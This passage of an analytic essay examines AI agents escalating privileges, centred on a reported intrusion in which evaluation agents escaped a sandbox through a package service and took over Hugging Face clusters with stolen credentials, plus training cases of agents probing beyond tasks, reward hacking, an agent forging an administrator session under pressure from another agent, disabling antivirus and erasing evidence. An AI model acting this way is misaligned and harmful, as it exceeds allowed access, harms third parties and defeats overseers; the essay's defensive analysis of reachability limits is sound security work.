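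With the node's identity, the agents could request tokens from the cluster for a storage program that had much wider rights than the worker, including permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. By 19:53 the agents had root access to a node. Six minutes later, they used the password from the worker's files to enter an internal database.

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes stores credentials. One of these objects held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traces everything the agents did for the rest of that day and the following day to their reading of that object.

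One of the 136 keys allowed machines to join Hugging Face's private network, and the agents used it to enroll devices 181 times. Another belonged to a connector, an internal service through which staff and programs reach the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector a single credential with full administrator rights to all the clusters. At 22:43 the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second.

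The two companies disagree about some details. OpenAI says that an agent stole the connector's credential shortly before midnight by reading it with a worker's token. It reports that the connector listed about 54 destinations, and that the agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face thinks the agents reached most of the clusters on which the connector had administrator rights. Both companies say that one shared credential gave access to several clusters.

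OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 workers. The agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face's times are consistent with this, since 10:10 to 22:43 is 12 hours and 33 minutes. The agents spent nearly ten hours of that getting root access to a node and less than three getting from there to the two clusters. The split is approximate, because METR puts the first code execution in the afternoon.

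Over the next two days, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and forged identity tokens with a stolen signing key. The only customer content they accessed, according to Hugging Face, was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, after it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

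By then the attack had long since slowed. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of July 12, and that the agents had learned little that helped them trick the scorer. So it is unclear how much further they would have gone if Hugging Face had responded more slowly.

### Which steps needed a software flaw

The path to the clusters combined existing permissions, credentials left where the agents could read them, and previously unknown software faults.

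| What the agents used | What it gave them | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access to Artifactory | A way to communicate | Permission already granted |
| A flaw in Artifactory | The internet | Unknown software fault |
| A Modal customer's open application | A base outside OpenAI | Permission already granted |
| User tokens in a public dataset | Accounts that could upload datasets | Credential left readable |
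| A flaw in the dataset loader | A worker's files, with the credentials in them | Unknown software fault |
| Another flaw in the loader | The ability to run code on workers | Unknown software fault |
| The worker's token and the node's credentials | The node's identity in the cluster | Credential left readable |
| Rights to issue tokens and create pods | Root access to a node | Permission already granted |
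| A secret object | 136 keys | Credential left readable |
| The connector's administrator rights | Control of several clusters | Permission already granted |

Some rows could go in more than one category. The Modal customer presumably didn't mean to let strangers run code, but the application granted that access to everyone. The agents could use the connector's rights only because its credential was readable. Even so, all three software faults come before the point where the agents could run code on a worker. To get from there to the clusters, they needed only existing permissions and readable credentials.

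Delinea instead describes the chain as twelve steps, of which ten were "reads" and two involved the agents creating tokens with material they had already read. This count doesn't match Delinea's own labels, which mark only four steps as reads. The others include uploading a file, running code and using a credential. Delinea's chain also starts with the upload to Hugging Face and omits the flaw in Artifactory. Its main observation is still useful, because the agents did gain their privileges inside Hugging Face with credentials they had read, but they had to exploit a flaw first.

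For Hugging Face, the case is strong evidence in favor of a reachability limit. The worker's job was to process datasets, so it didn't need control of the company's clusters. Someone who drew an attack graph before July, starting from a worker, could have included every later arrow without predicting either flaw in the loader, because the company had set the permissions and stored the keys. They needed only to ask what an intruder could reach from a worker, which is also what the imaginary company should ask about its build server.

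The graph would also have shown which repairs were likely to fail. If Hugging Face had given each cluster its own connector credential but kept them all in the same secret object, the agents would still have obtained every credential with one read. To shrink the reachable set, the company would also have had to store the credentials separately or block the path from the worker's node to that object.

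The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, whose decision was more like the one about the build assistant. OpenAI had given its agents access to a package service. No intended permission led from that service to Hugging Face's clusters, so an ordinary review of the agents' reachable set would probably have found little wrong.

A stricter analysis, using Miller and Shapiro's worst-case bound, would have identified the agents' path to the internet. The agents could send requests to Artifactory, and Artifactory could send requests to the internet, so the bound includes the internet even if no flaw is known. But the same reasoning counts the database behind almost any website as reachable by every visitor. A company that applied this bound everywhere would have to reject most useful connections.

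Agents had taken control of Artifactory less than two weeks earlier. That gave OpenAI a better reason than a general theory about hostile programs to treat everything Artifactory could reach as something the agents might reach too.

### What the action counts measure

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the attack, gives the exact number of recovered actions as 17,613, in about 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

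| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving into the clusters and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Delinea describes most of these actions as failures, which fits the idea of a patient search. However, the total isn't a good measure of how much searching the agents did. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on the agents' outside base and matched them with its own records, so the total leaves out work that stayed inside OpenAI, where METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The total also includes many actions that had other purposes, such as maintaining control of machines or moving data. A failed action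 might also be a mistyped command rather than a dead end on the graph.

Delinea reports that only 271 of the 17,613 actions, about 1.5%, belonged to the three phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. But the agents must have taken more than 271 actions inside the company, because Hugging Face recorded 11,569 actions on July 11 and 12, when they were moving through its clusters and network. Delinea also mentions 181 enrollments in the private network and 84 refused operations on credentials and keys. If each of these counted as one action in the three phases, only six of the 271 would be left for everything else.

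Either a single recorded action could include several operations, or the three phases leave out much of the activity inside the company. The figure may still be a reasonable count of the actions that moved the agents from one internal system to another, but it doesn't show that the agents used the other 98.5% to find the path.

Even 271 actions would give a defender about a 93% chance of noticing at least one, assuming the 1% chance per trial from the earlier example. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs into a recognizable attack, but it rated the alert too low to call the on-call team, which delayed the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the agents moved through the clusters over a weekend.

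### Which barriers held

Several of Hugging Face's controls worked automatically. The node's cloud account refused every request to change the company's cloud resources. The destructive requests would have done no damage even if allowed, because the agents had marked them as dry runs, which only check whether an action is permitted. The refusals still show that controlling a node didn't give the agents control of the whole cloud account.

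Hugging Face also refused 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys. The agents could not reach the main production database, which accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. Their attempts to connect timed out twice. They did enter a smaller, internal database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed it or copied it in bulk.

According to Delinea, execution policies blocked an attempt to compromise the pipeline that builds Hugging Face's software. OpenAI's account suggests the attempt came closer to succeeding. The agents changed a private code repository, opened a draft proposal to merge their changes and set off an automated job that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the changes, and they did not reach Hugging Face's products.

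Delinea's list of successful controls also includes a filter on the web addresses that a worker could fetch. The filter rejected the agents' early attempts to make a worker contact the cloud metadata service. The agents then had the worker read local files. Once they could run code on a worker, they got the node's credentials from the same metadata service by a route that the filter did not cover.

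Similarly, the cluster refused when an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol tried to read secret objects with a node's credentials, but other agents read secret objects that night with tokens they had obtained for the storage program. OpenAI's outbound network controls had failed in the same way two days earlier, when they stopped an agent that then left through Artifactory instead.

Counting refused attempts makes the barriers look more effective than they were. Each refusal removes an arrow from the graph, but the resource stays reachable as long as another route leads to it. The production database seems to have been the best protected of the resources the agents tried to reach, but the evidence is only that they found no route to it during about two and a half days inside the company.

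### Tolerated weaknesses, working barriers and missing safeguards

Supporters of a reachability limit see the incident as a search that joined weaknesses that separate teams could each tolerate. Hugging Face similarly says, in a passage quoted by Willison, that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed with which the attacker can replace a failed one. The connector is a good example of a tolerated weakness, because using one credential for every cluster is convenient and does no harm until someone gets into the place where the company keeps it.

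This interpretation fits the second half of the path better than the first. The agents took less than three hours to get from a node to control of two clusters, which suggests this part wasn't very hard to find. SANS Internet Storm Center thinks the operator's speed and autonomy were new, rather than its moves. It was more unusual that the agents found flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's loader within a few days. Agents that easily find new flaws pose a different problem from agents that easily search existing permissions, although a company is better protected against both if it limits what an attacker can reach through each program.

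Those who prefer practical exploitability can cite the database, the cloud account and the 84 refused operations. Ordinary barriers kept a large group of capable agents away from some of Hugging Face's most important systems. They can also argue that the company didn't need to remove every path. A review that ranked weaknesses by likely damage should have put the 136-key object and the shared connector near the top, because so many paths ran through them.

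But such a review needs an estimate of who might attack and why. Unlike the profit-seeking attackers in Herley's analysis, these agents went through 41 workers and several clusters looking for clues about how a test was scored, which would be worth little to a criminal. An estimate based on criminals might still have rated the path as dangerous, because the stolen keys would have been valuable to them. It would have been less reliable for systems that hold only benchmark files, which the agents were looking for.

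People who emphasize conduct see the main failure as running the agents without their usual safeguards. OpenAI's later hundredfold reduction in such behavior supports this view, as do the missed opportunities to intervene. Staff knew on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the surrounding network, yet the evaluation continued. Stopping it then would have required no advance in training and no map of permissions.

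OpenAI couldn't have restored all the safeguards, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without them. But it could have watched the agents more closely and stopped any run in which they left their task, without affecting the measurements from other runs. Any developer that tests models without safeguards will need this kind of external control, as well as a sandbox that contains the models when they try to escape.

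Hugging Face hadn't chosen the models, written their instructions or known that the evaluation was taking place, so it could protect itself only through its own permissions, barriers and monitoring. OpenAI, as the agents' operator, could also have changed their tasks. The agents that started the search had instructions to hack and, in many cases, no legitimate way to succeed, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary job would try a token it happened to find.

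## Whether agents explore beyond their task during ordinary work

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had instructions to hack, whereas the build assistant only has to explain failed builds. Some security researchers assume that an agent with an ordinary job will stick to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, from January 2026, explicitly assumes that agents do not escalate their privileges unless an attacker's input prompts them to.

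The paper defines privilege escalation more broadly, as taking any action outside the smallest set that would fulfill the request, whatever the agent's reason. The build assistant would meet this definition if it presented the deployment token just to get a build working. But it would also meet it by reading a file that it turned out not to need, so a more useful test is whether an agent gains access that its operator didn't intend it to have.

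The researchers assumed this to narrow their study, not because they had found it to be true. They examined five attack routes, including prompt injection. Their defense, SEAGENT, checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules, and it stopped every type of attack in their benchmarks. That result doesn't show how often an agent oversteps when nobody attacks it. SEAGENT might still help then, because a rule that forbids a tool call applies whatever led the agent to make it.

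### Blocked tasks in training

Several cases from OpenAI's training runs contradict the assumption. On May 8, 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet connection and couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually launched an unsuccessful attack on Artifactory, the package service, to try to make it fetch the files.

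Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. On May 13 another agent in the same experiment, this time with internet access, needed the same file and couldn't find it by searching. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked for the file there, using a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token.

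The protein file search closely resembles the build assistant's situation. The task was apparently unrelated to hacking, no attacker had planted instructions, and the agent used someone else's credential because the ordinary approach had failed.

The agent mentioned earlier, which had to give a social media post a timestamp that the interface couldn't set, went further. It explored its environment widely and found that its browser ran with root privileges. It used the browser to overwrite the settings that determine who may act as an administrator, gave itself root access, and changed the time through another running program. This latent path was short. The browser had far more access than it needed, and nobody seems to have noticed until an agent had a reason to use it.

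OpenAI found these cases by searching the records of millions of runs, so they show that such behavior happens but not how common it is. The agents were also in training and ran without the instructions and action review that OpenAI adds to its products.

### How reward strengthens probing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The agent that changed the timestamp got a positive reward, because the post showed the right time. The reward evidently didn't depend on how the agent had done it.

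Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task that is impossible by legitimate means. In 95 of them it stops and reports the problem. In the other five it probes its environment, and one of these succeeds. A common type of training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group, which here is 0.01:

| What the agent does | Attempts | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
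| Stops and reports the problem | 95 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Probes and fails | 4 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Probes and succeeds | 1 | 1 | +0.99 |

The differences add up to +0.95 for the five probing attempts and −0.95 for the 95 honest reports. Training therefore makes probing more likely and reporting less likely, even though probing fails four times out of five. Real methods are more complicated, but any method that rewards only the result will have this tendency on a broken task.

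Training favors honest reports instead if they earn a higher reward than probing. Probing has an average reward of 0.2 in this example, so a report that earned 0.5 would beat it. OpenAI's newer practice of rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken should work this way, provided the graders can tell when a task really is broken. Otherwise the model may learn to give up on hard tasks.

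OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during part of a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the intrusion. It was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but says the scale of training makes it hard to guarantee that every problem has a legitimate solution.

Tasks with a legitimate solution can reward probing too. One agent had to recreate a software library and could test its version against a hidden original. It found a way to write files to where the original was stored, copied the original and got a positive reward. According to OpenAI, though, the great majority of cheating involves finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and developers often want a capable agent to take shortcuts. Trainers therefore can't penalize every unexpected method,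 and an agent may learn a general habit of looking around from many acceptable examples and a few bad ones.

### Unsolved tasks in a hacking test

OpenAI also published figures on when agents strayed from their tasks. These figures come from ExploitGym, where the agents had instructions to hack, so they don't measure behavior during ordinary work.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

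The contrast is too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being stuck. Agents with solvable tasks often finish early, so they have less time to find a message board. They also have less to ask about if they find one. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, although the test's creators think some may be.

The evidence on reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model may produce while working on a problem, is somewhat better because OpenAI set the limits itself. Agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board, though some of the limits were far above those in OpenAI's products. The difference might only reflect that agents have more opportunities to stray when they take more steps. If an agent had a constant 0.1% chance of probing at each step, it would probe in about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs.

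For the invented company, both explanations support making the build assistant stop and report after a fixed number of failed attempts, which leaves it less time to start looking at tokens. But the assistant will also give up on some builds it could have repaired legitimately. The company can't use the 93% figure to estimate how often its assistant would go beyond its task, because that figure comes from a hacking test and the assistant is doing ordinary work.

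### Incidents during everyday tasks

In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported on an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant exploited a flaw in the booking system to get him places in classes months further ahead than members could normally book. When he also asked for a better position on a waitlist, the assistant found that one user could cancel another's place and removed a stranger from the list.

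The gym's booking system let the agent cancel another member's place from an ordinary member's account, without a stolen credential. A complete permission graph would therefore have had an arrow from every member to every other member's place. A person could presumably have found this too, but few people would examine a booking system that closely to move up one place on a waitlist.

A coding assistant caused a different kind of damage when it exposed live credentials during a routine code review, as TechRadar reported in November (Udinmwen, 2026, *'I leaked secrets'*). When the assistant couldn't find its configuration file, it collected all of the computer's variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords. It admitted leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after repeatedly reading whole configuration files over ten sessions. An agent's admission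 is weak evidence by itself, since agents sometimes make up accounts of what they have done, as dos Santos found in the runs without a harness.

Exposing credentials, as the coding assistant did, is different from using them to enter another system, but it can create a new permission path. If the build assistant copied the deployment token into a report that the whole company can read, everyone there would gain the route to the customer database, even if the assistant never tried the token.

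The most extensive evidence from real companies is also about exposure. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organizations had posted publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub through their coding agents. Heaton (2026) explains the cause in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. Developers often ask an agent to make a change and attach screenshots for the reviewers. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a proposed change but not images, so some agents made a public repository for the screenshots and linked to it from the private proposal.

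The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would have missed it. Programs that search for leaked passwords also tend to scan text but not images.

As in the training cases, the agents lacked a function they needed and found another way to finish, and the companies' data became public as a result. The agents had permission to create public repositories and bypassed no access control. The example may therefore not contradict the assumption that agents don't escalate their privileges without an attacker, depending on how strictly one defines escalation.

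Glow sells security software and went looking for leaks. Its total can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many times agents faced the same obstacle and either left the pictures out or asked the developer what to do. Still, the problem is so widespread that it is hard to blame on one badly configured agent.

### The agent that forged an administrator's session

In spring 2026, news stories described an agent that was supposed to fetch a document and used a credential it had found. The original report, *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) by the security laboratory Irregular, describes two separate experiments that are easy to confuse. Irregular set up a fictional company's network and ran agents on it. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, the agents used publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

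In the document experiment, an employee asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a report on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent passed the question to an analyst agent, which had an ordinary user's login. The analyst found that only administrators could open the report, so it apologized and stopped.

The lead agent wouldn't accept this. It made up an emergency, with a furious board of directors, and told the analyst to use every exploit it could. The analyst then looked up the wiki software's source code and found a secret key written into it, which the software used to sign the small file that identifies the logged-in user. With the key, the analyst forged a file that identified it as an administrator, opened the report and returned the answer.

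In another experiment, on a backup server, an attacker asked an agent to download a file that was really malware. When the antivirus program blocked the download, the agent tried to turn the program off, although the attacker never asked it to disable anything. The agent lacked permission, but it then found an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used it to disable the antivirus program and completed the download.

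Only the document experiment therefore tests whether an agent will escalate for an ordinary user. However, the lead agent had high-pressure instructions to be ruthless and to make its subordinates work around obstacles creatively, including the line "Do not take no for an answer!" Irregular argues that developers often write this way because it makes agents more successful. That is plausible for a phrase such as "this task is urgent", but the full instructions seem stronger than most companies would use. Before the pressure began, the analyst had responded to the refusal as its operator would want.

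Irregular also thinks that adding an instruction such as "be creative but not malicious" isn't a reliable fix. This could be compatible with OpenAI's finding that product instructions and software can cut overstepping more than a hundredfold, because instructions can make the behavior much rarer without eliminating it. Irregular's results suggest that the wrong instructions can make it more common.

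Irregular doesn't give success rates. It reports seeing the analyst's conduct in several runs, and says that after the antivirus program blocked the file, the backup agent was more likely to refuse than to continue. The experiments are best read as demonstrations that the behavior is possible with common tools.

The report also describes two cases from outside its laboratory. In February 2026, according to a Reddit post that Irregular cites, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met a password prompt and found another way to get root access. In the other case, from an Anthropic document, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it knew belonged to a different user. This is nearly the same as the build assistant picking up the deployment token, and again nobody had told the model to attack anything.

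### Measured rates

Two sets of tests give rates, but neither sampled ordinary work. Defense One (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet in 19 of 122 tests (about 16%) run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, created a second account to endorse it, and later erased evidence of this. These were security tests, so the agents were given tasks much closer to hacking than a build assistant would be.

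Anthropic's tests are closer to the question, because they measured whether a model used access from outside its permitted area. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported how often three models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
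|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The two lower figures are practically the same. If the true rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Mythos 5, which published the malicious Python package described earlier, used outside access about twelve times as often as either of the other models. A company that estimated how its assistant behaves with one model would need a new estimate after switching to another, even one with a similar name.

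The weakened sandbox is useful for comparing models because researchers can only see whether a model would use an opening if there is one. Most everyday tasks presumably offer fewer openings, so 3.1% is not a reliable estimate of the share of everyday tasks in which Mythos 5.2 oversteps. The figure could also be too low, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

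To apply such a rate to its own assistant, the invented company would need to know how often the assistant encounters a similar opening. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 builds a year, and in 2% of them it is stuck and has a working token available. If it tries the token in 3.1% of those 200 builds, it will make about six attempts a year. That is 0.062% of all builds, which sounds negligible as a per-task rate.

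### From one task to thousands

If there is a chance q of overstepping in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in n tasks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Chance per task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An assistant that oversteps in one of every 1,000 tasks will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000. But a person who supervised its first 100 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

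Independence is a poor assumption when many tasks share a cause of failure. Suppose the build assistant always has what it needs in nine years out of ten. In the tenth year, an outage blocks 1,000 of its 10,000 builds, and it tries the token in 1% of those. It makes about ten attempts close together in that year and none in the others, an average of one a year, or 0.01% of builds. The table would put the chance of at least one attempt in a given year at 63%, but the real chance is about 10%.

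The average number of attempts is the same in both versions, because adding up averages doesn't require independence. So the company can use the average to estimate its expected loss if each attempt does about the same damage. It can't use the table to predict how many years will pass without an attempt, or treat several such years as good evidence that the assistant is safe.

One attempt can also change the chance of the next. The agents in OpenAI's training runs left notes that later agents found, and some of the later agents started leaving their own. If the build assistant wrote in its report that the deployment token had solved the problem, the agent in the next run might read the report and try the token immediately. A developer who read the report could revoke the token first, and later attempts to use it would fail.

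## Whether the reachable set can be calculated

The reachable set is appealing as a limit largely because, unlike how often an agent oversteps, it doesn't depend on the agent's model, instructions or task. But the company has to be able to calculate it. That was easy for the build assistant's graph, which had only a few arrows that didn't change. It is harder in a real system, where people and programs create accounts and pass on access, so using one permission can add a new arrow.

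### A question with no general answer

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with a table. Each row is a subject (a user or program that can act), and each column is an object (anything a subject can act on, including other subjects). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A fixed list of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

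A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't have it before. The company is asking about a leak when it asks whether any sequence of steps could give the build assistant the right to read the customer database. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer such questions correctly for every system the model can describe.

Their proof uses Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build any Turing machine out of access rights:

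1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the subject for the current cell has.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Suppose a rule says that a machine in state q that reads X should write Y, move left and switch to state p. The command checks that a subject has q and X, deletes both, and gives Y to that subject and p to the one on its left.
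4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents a Turing machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always determine whether a right leaks could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

It may still be possible to analyze a particular company's network. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result leaves open individual cases and restricted kinds of system, and they gave a method for systems in which each command performs only one operation. That restriction is severe, because even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how hard these single-operation systems are to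 check.

Real computers are finite, so in principle a program could check every state they can reach. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is solvable if nobody can create new subjects or objects, but that it is still among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact methods for such problems probably need exponential time in the worst case.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved similar results for AI agents with tools. In one of their examples, an agent runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting the agent's behavior requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes, which no procedure can do in every case. This is more of a problem for people who want to rely on an agent's conduct than for a company calculating a reachable set, because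 the set includes whatever the agent could do, whether or not it will. But Franco and Gershenson also showed that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, which does affect reachability. If one agent can read a password and another can connect to the server that accepts it, calculating a separate set for each may miss what the pair can do.

### Four rules that make it easy

Researchers responded to the 1976 result by looking for simpler systems. The best known is the take-grant model, a graph in which arrows between subjects and objects represent rights. Two of these rights, "take" and "grant", control how access spreads:

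| Rule | What Alice needs | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Take | The take right over Bob | Copy any right that Bob has |
| Grant | The grant right over Bob | Give Bob any right that she has |
| Create | Nothing | Make a new subject or object and choose her rights over it |
| Remove | Some right over Bob | Give up that right |

Alice has to be a subject, but Bob can be a passive object, such as a build log that contains a token. Anyone who can read the log can take the rights the token gives.

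*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) shows how to decide whether access can spread from one subject to another under these rules. In a graph that contains only subjects, Alice can eventually get a right if somebody has it and a chain of take and grant arrows connects her to that person, whichever way each arrow points. A program therefore only has to trace which subjects are connected, which takes time proportional to the size of the starting graph, even though Create lets the graph grow forever. Passive objects add some conditions about direction, but the time stays proportional to the graph's size.

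Surprisingly, access can pass in either direction between two cooperating subjects, whichever one holds the take or grant right over the other. Suppose Alice can take rights from Bob, and Bob wants to read a file that only Alice can read. Bob creates a folder and gives himself take and grant rights over it. Alice takes the grant right over the folder from Bob and uses it to give the folder the right to read the file. Bob then takes that right from the folder.

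*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* makes a similar assumption about agents. It treats any channel between two agents as two-way, even if one only delegates tasks to the other, because the second agent's results can contain text that influences the first.

### Sharing, theft and persuasion

In the folder example, Alice helped Bob. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) separates access that depends on this kind of help from access that doesn't. Bob can *share* a right if he can get it when everyone cooperates. He can *steal* it if he doesn't have it yet and can get it without any original owner granting it to anybody. Snyder proved that a subject can steal a right exactly when it can acquire the take right over an owner.

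The build assistant's path is theft in this sense because the backup account has the right to read the customer database and never grants it. The assistant gets the account's password, which amounts to the take right over the account. If the company revokes the deployment token, the theft is no longer possible.

Suppose the company also has a restore agent, which can read the database and give other programs temporary access to it. The build assistant could ask for access to a customer record, saying that a test depends on it. If the restore agent agrees, this is sharing, because an owner granted the right. A check for theft alone would report that the database is safe.

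For an agent that can persuade or trigger other programs, sharing is therefore usually the better model. Snyder excluded grants by owners because someone who gives a right away can hardly claim later that it was stolen. But the company would object if the restore agent gave away customer records, even willingly. The company also cannot assume that the restore agent would refuse, since during the July intrusion one agent set aside its doubts on another agent's word. Even Snyder's definition of theft allows an owner to help in other ways, since the owner "could be duped".

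*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses a definition close to sharing. The definition covers every operation an agent can cause the system to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

Taken literally, though, sharing assumes that everyone cooperates, even a database administrator who would never agree. Harrison and colleagues suggested removing "reliable" subjects from the table before checking for leaks. The company could remove its administrators and any programs that apply a fixed rule however a request is worded, but it should probably leave the restore agent in. Setting a reachability limit therefore still requires some judgment about behavior.

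Snyder also showed how to calculate the fewest subjects that must act for a right to spread. The path through the build log needs only the assistant to act, while the path through the restore agent needs two subjects. This number could be a rough guide to a path's difficulty, but it doesn't measure how easily the second subject can be persuaded.

Access can also spread when no right is transferred, as in Miller and Shapiro's example of the copied password file. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, pointed out that the original take-grant rules miss such cases and added four rules to cover them, including one for a shared mailbox that one user writes to and another reads. They warned that some systems may let access spread in ways that these rules don't cover either.

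### The build assistant's set, round by round

To calculate a reachable set, a program starts with what the credential directly allows. It then adds everything that one more arrow leads to, and repeats this until a round adds nothing. Leaving out the imaginary restore agent, the build assistant's calculation goes as follows:

| Round | New access | Resources in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Source code, test results, build log | 3 |
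| 1 | Deployment token, from the log | 3 |
| 2 | Build server, with the token | 4 |
| 3 | Backup account, with the password on the server | 4 |
| 4 | Customer database, as the backup account | 5 |
| 5 | Nothing | 5 |

The token and the backup account are means of access, so they don't count toward the company's 200 resources. The calculation must end, because it stops when a round adds nothing new and the list of things to add is finite.

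The calculation is also fast. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that works this way on whole networks, using known software flaws as well as permissions. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, the program analyzed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

The difficult part is knowing which arrows to draw. In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) apply a similar calculation to accounts on Amazon's cloud service. They reviewed more than 14,000 operations the service supports and found 219 kinds of arrow through which permissions can spread. Their main example is based on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a machine whose role allowed it to assume a second role that could read the stored data.

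### When the set is too large

The calculation is fast because it never removes a privilege from the reachable set. It assumes that gaining one privilege never makes it harder to gain another, which Ou and colleagues call monotonicity. This assumption is often reasonable for an intruder collecting passwords, but it can produce paths that nobody could complete.

Suppose the build server accepts deployment tokens only during a release, so the assistant can start jobs only then. The company removes the backup password from the server before each release and puts it back only after every job has stopped, so no job can ever read it. The calculation would still add the server in round 2 and keep it, then add the backup account in round 3. The calculated set would therefore include the database, even though the assistant can't reach it.

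To avoid this mistake, a program has to track which conditions hold at the same time. Twenty on/off conditions have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and each further condition doubles the number, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, as the 1976 result suggests.

When the set is used as a limit, it's safer for it to be too large than too small. The company might waste $10,000 moving a password that was already out of reach, but it wouldn't overlook an exposed database. The extra path may also be a real risk, because it opens as soon as somebody forgets to remove the password before a release.

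### When the set is too small

An omitted arrow is more dangerous. If the graph's makers don't know that the build log contains a token, the calculation stops after one round with three resources. Every step is correct, but the result leaves out the build server and the customer database. In a larger network, one missing arrow could exclude thousands of resources from the result.

Some tools leave out arrows by design, as BloodHound's first version did. *SkyEye* (2025), which examines tools for Amazon's cloud, says a tool will miss part of what an account can reach if it doesn't follow chains through several accounts. The tools that Hu and Khurshid compared follow some of these chains, but no existing tool fully covered any of the five general ways the pair identified for an account to gain permissions.

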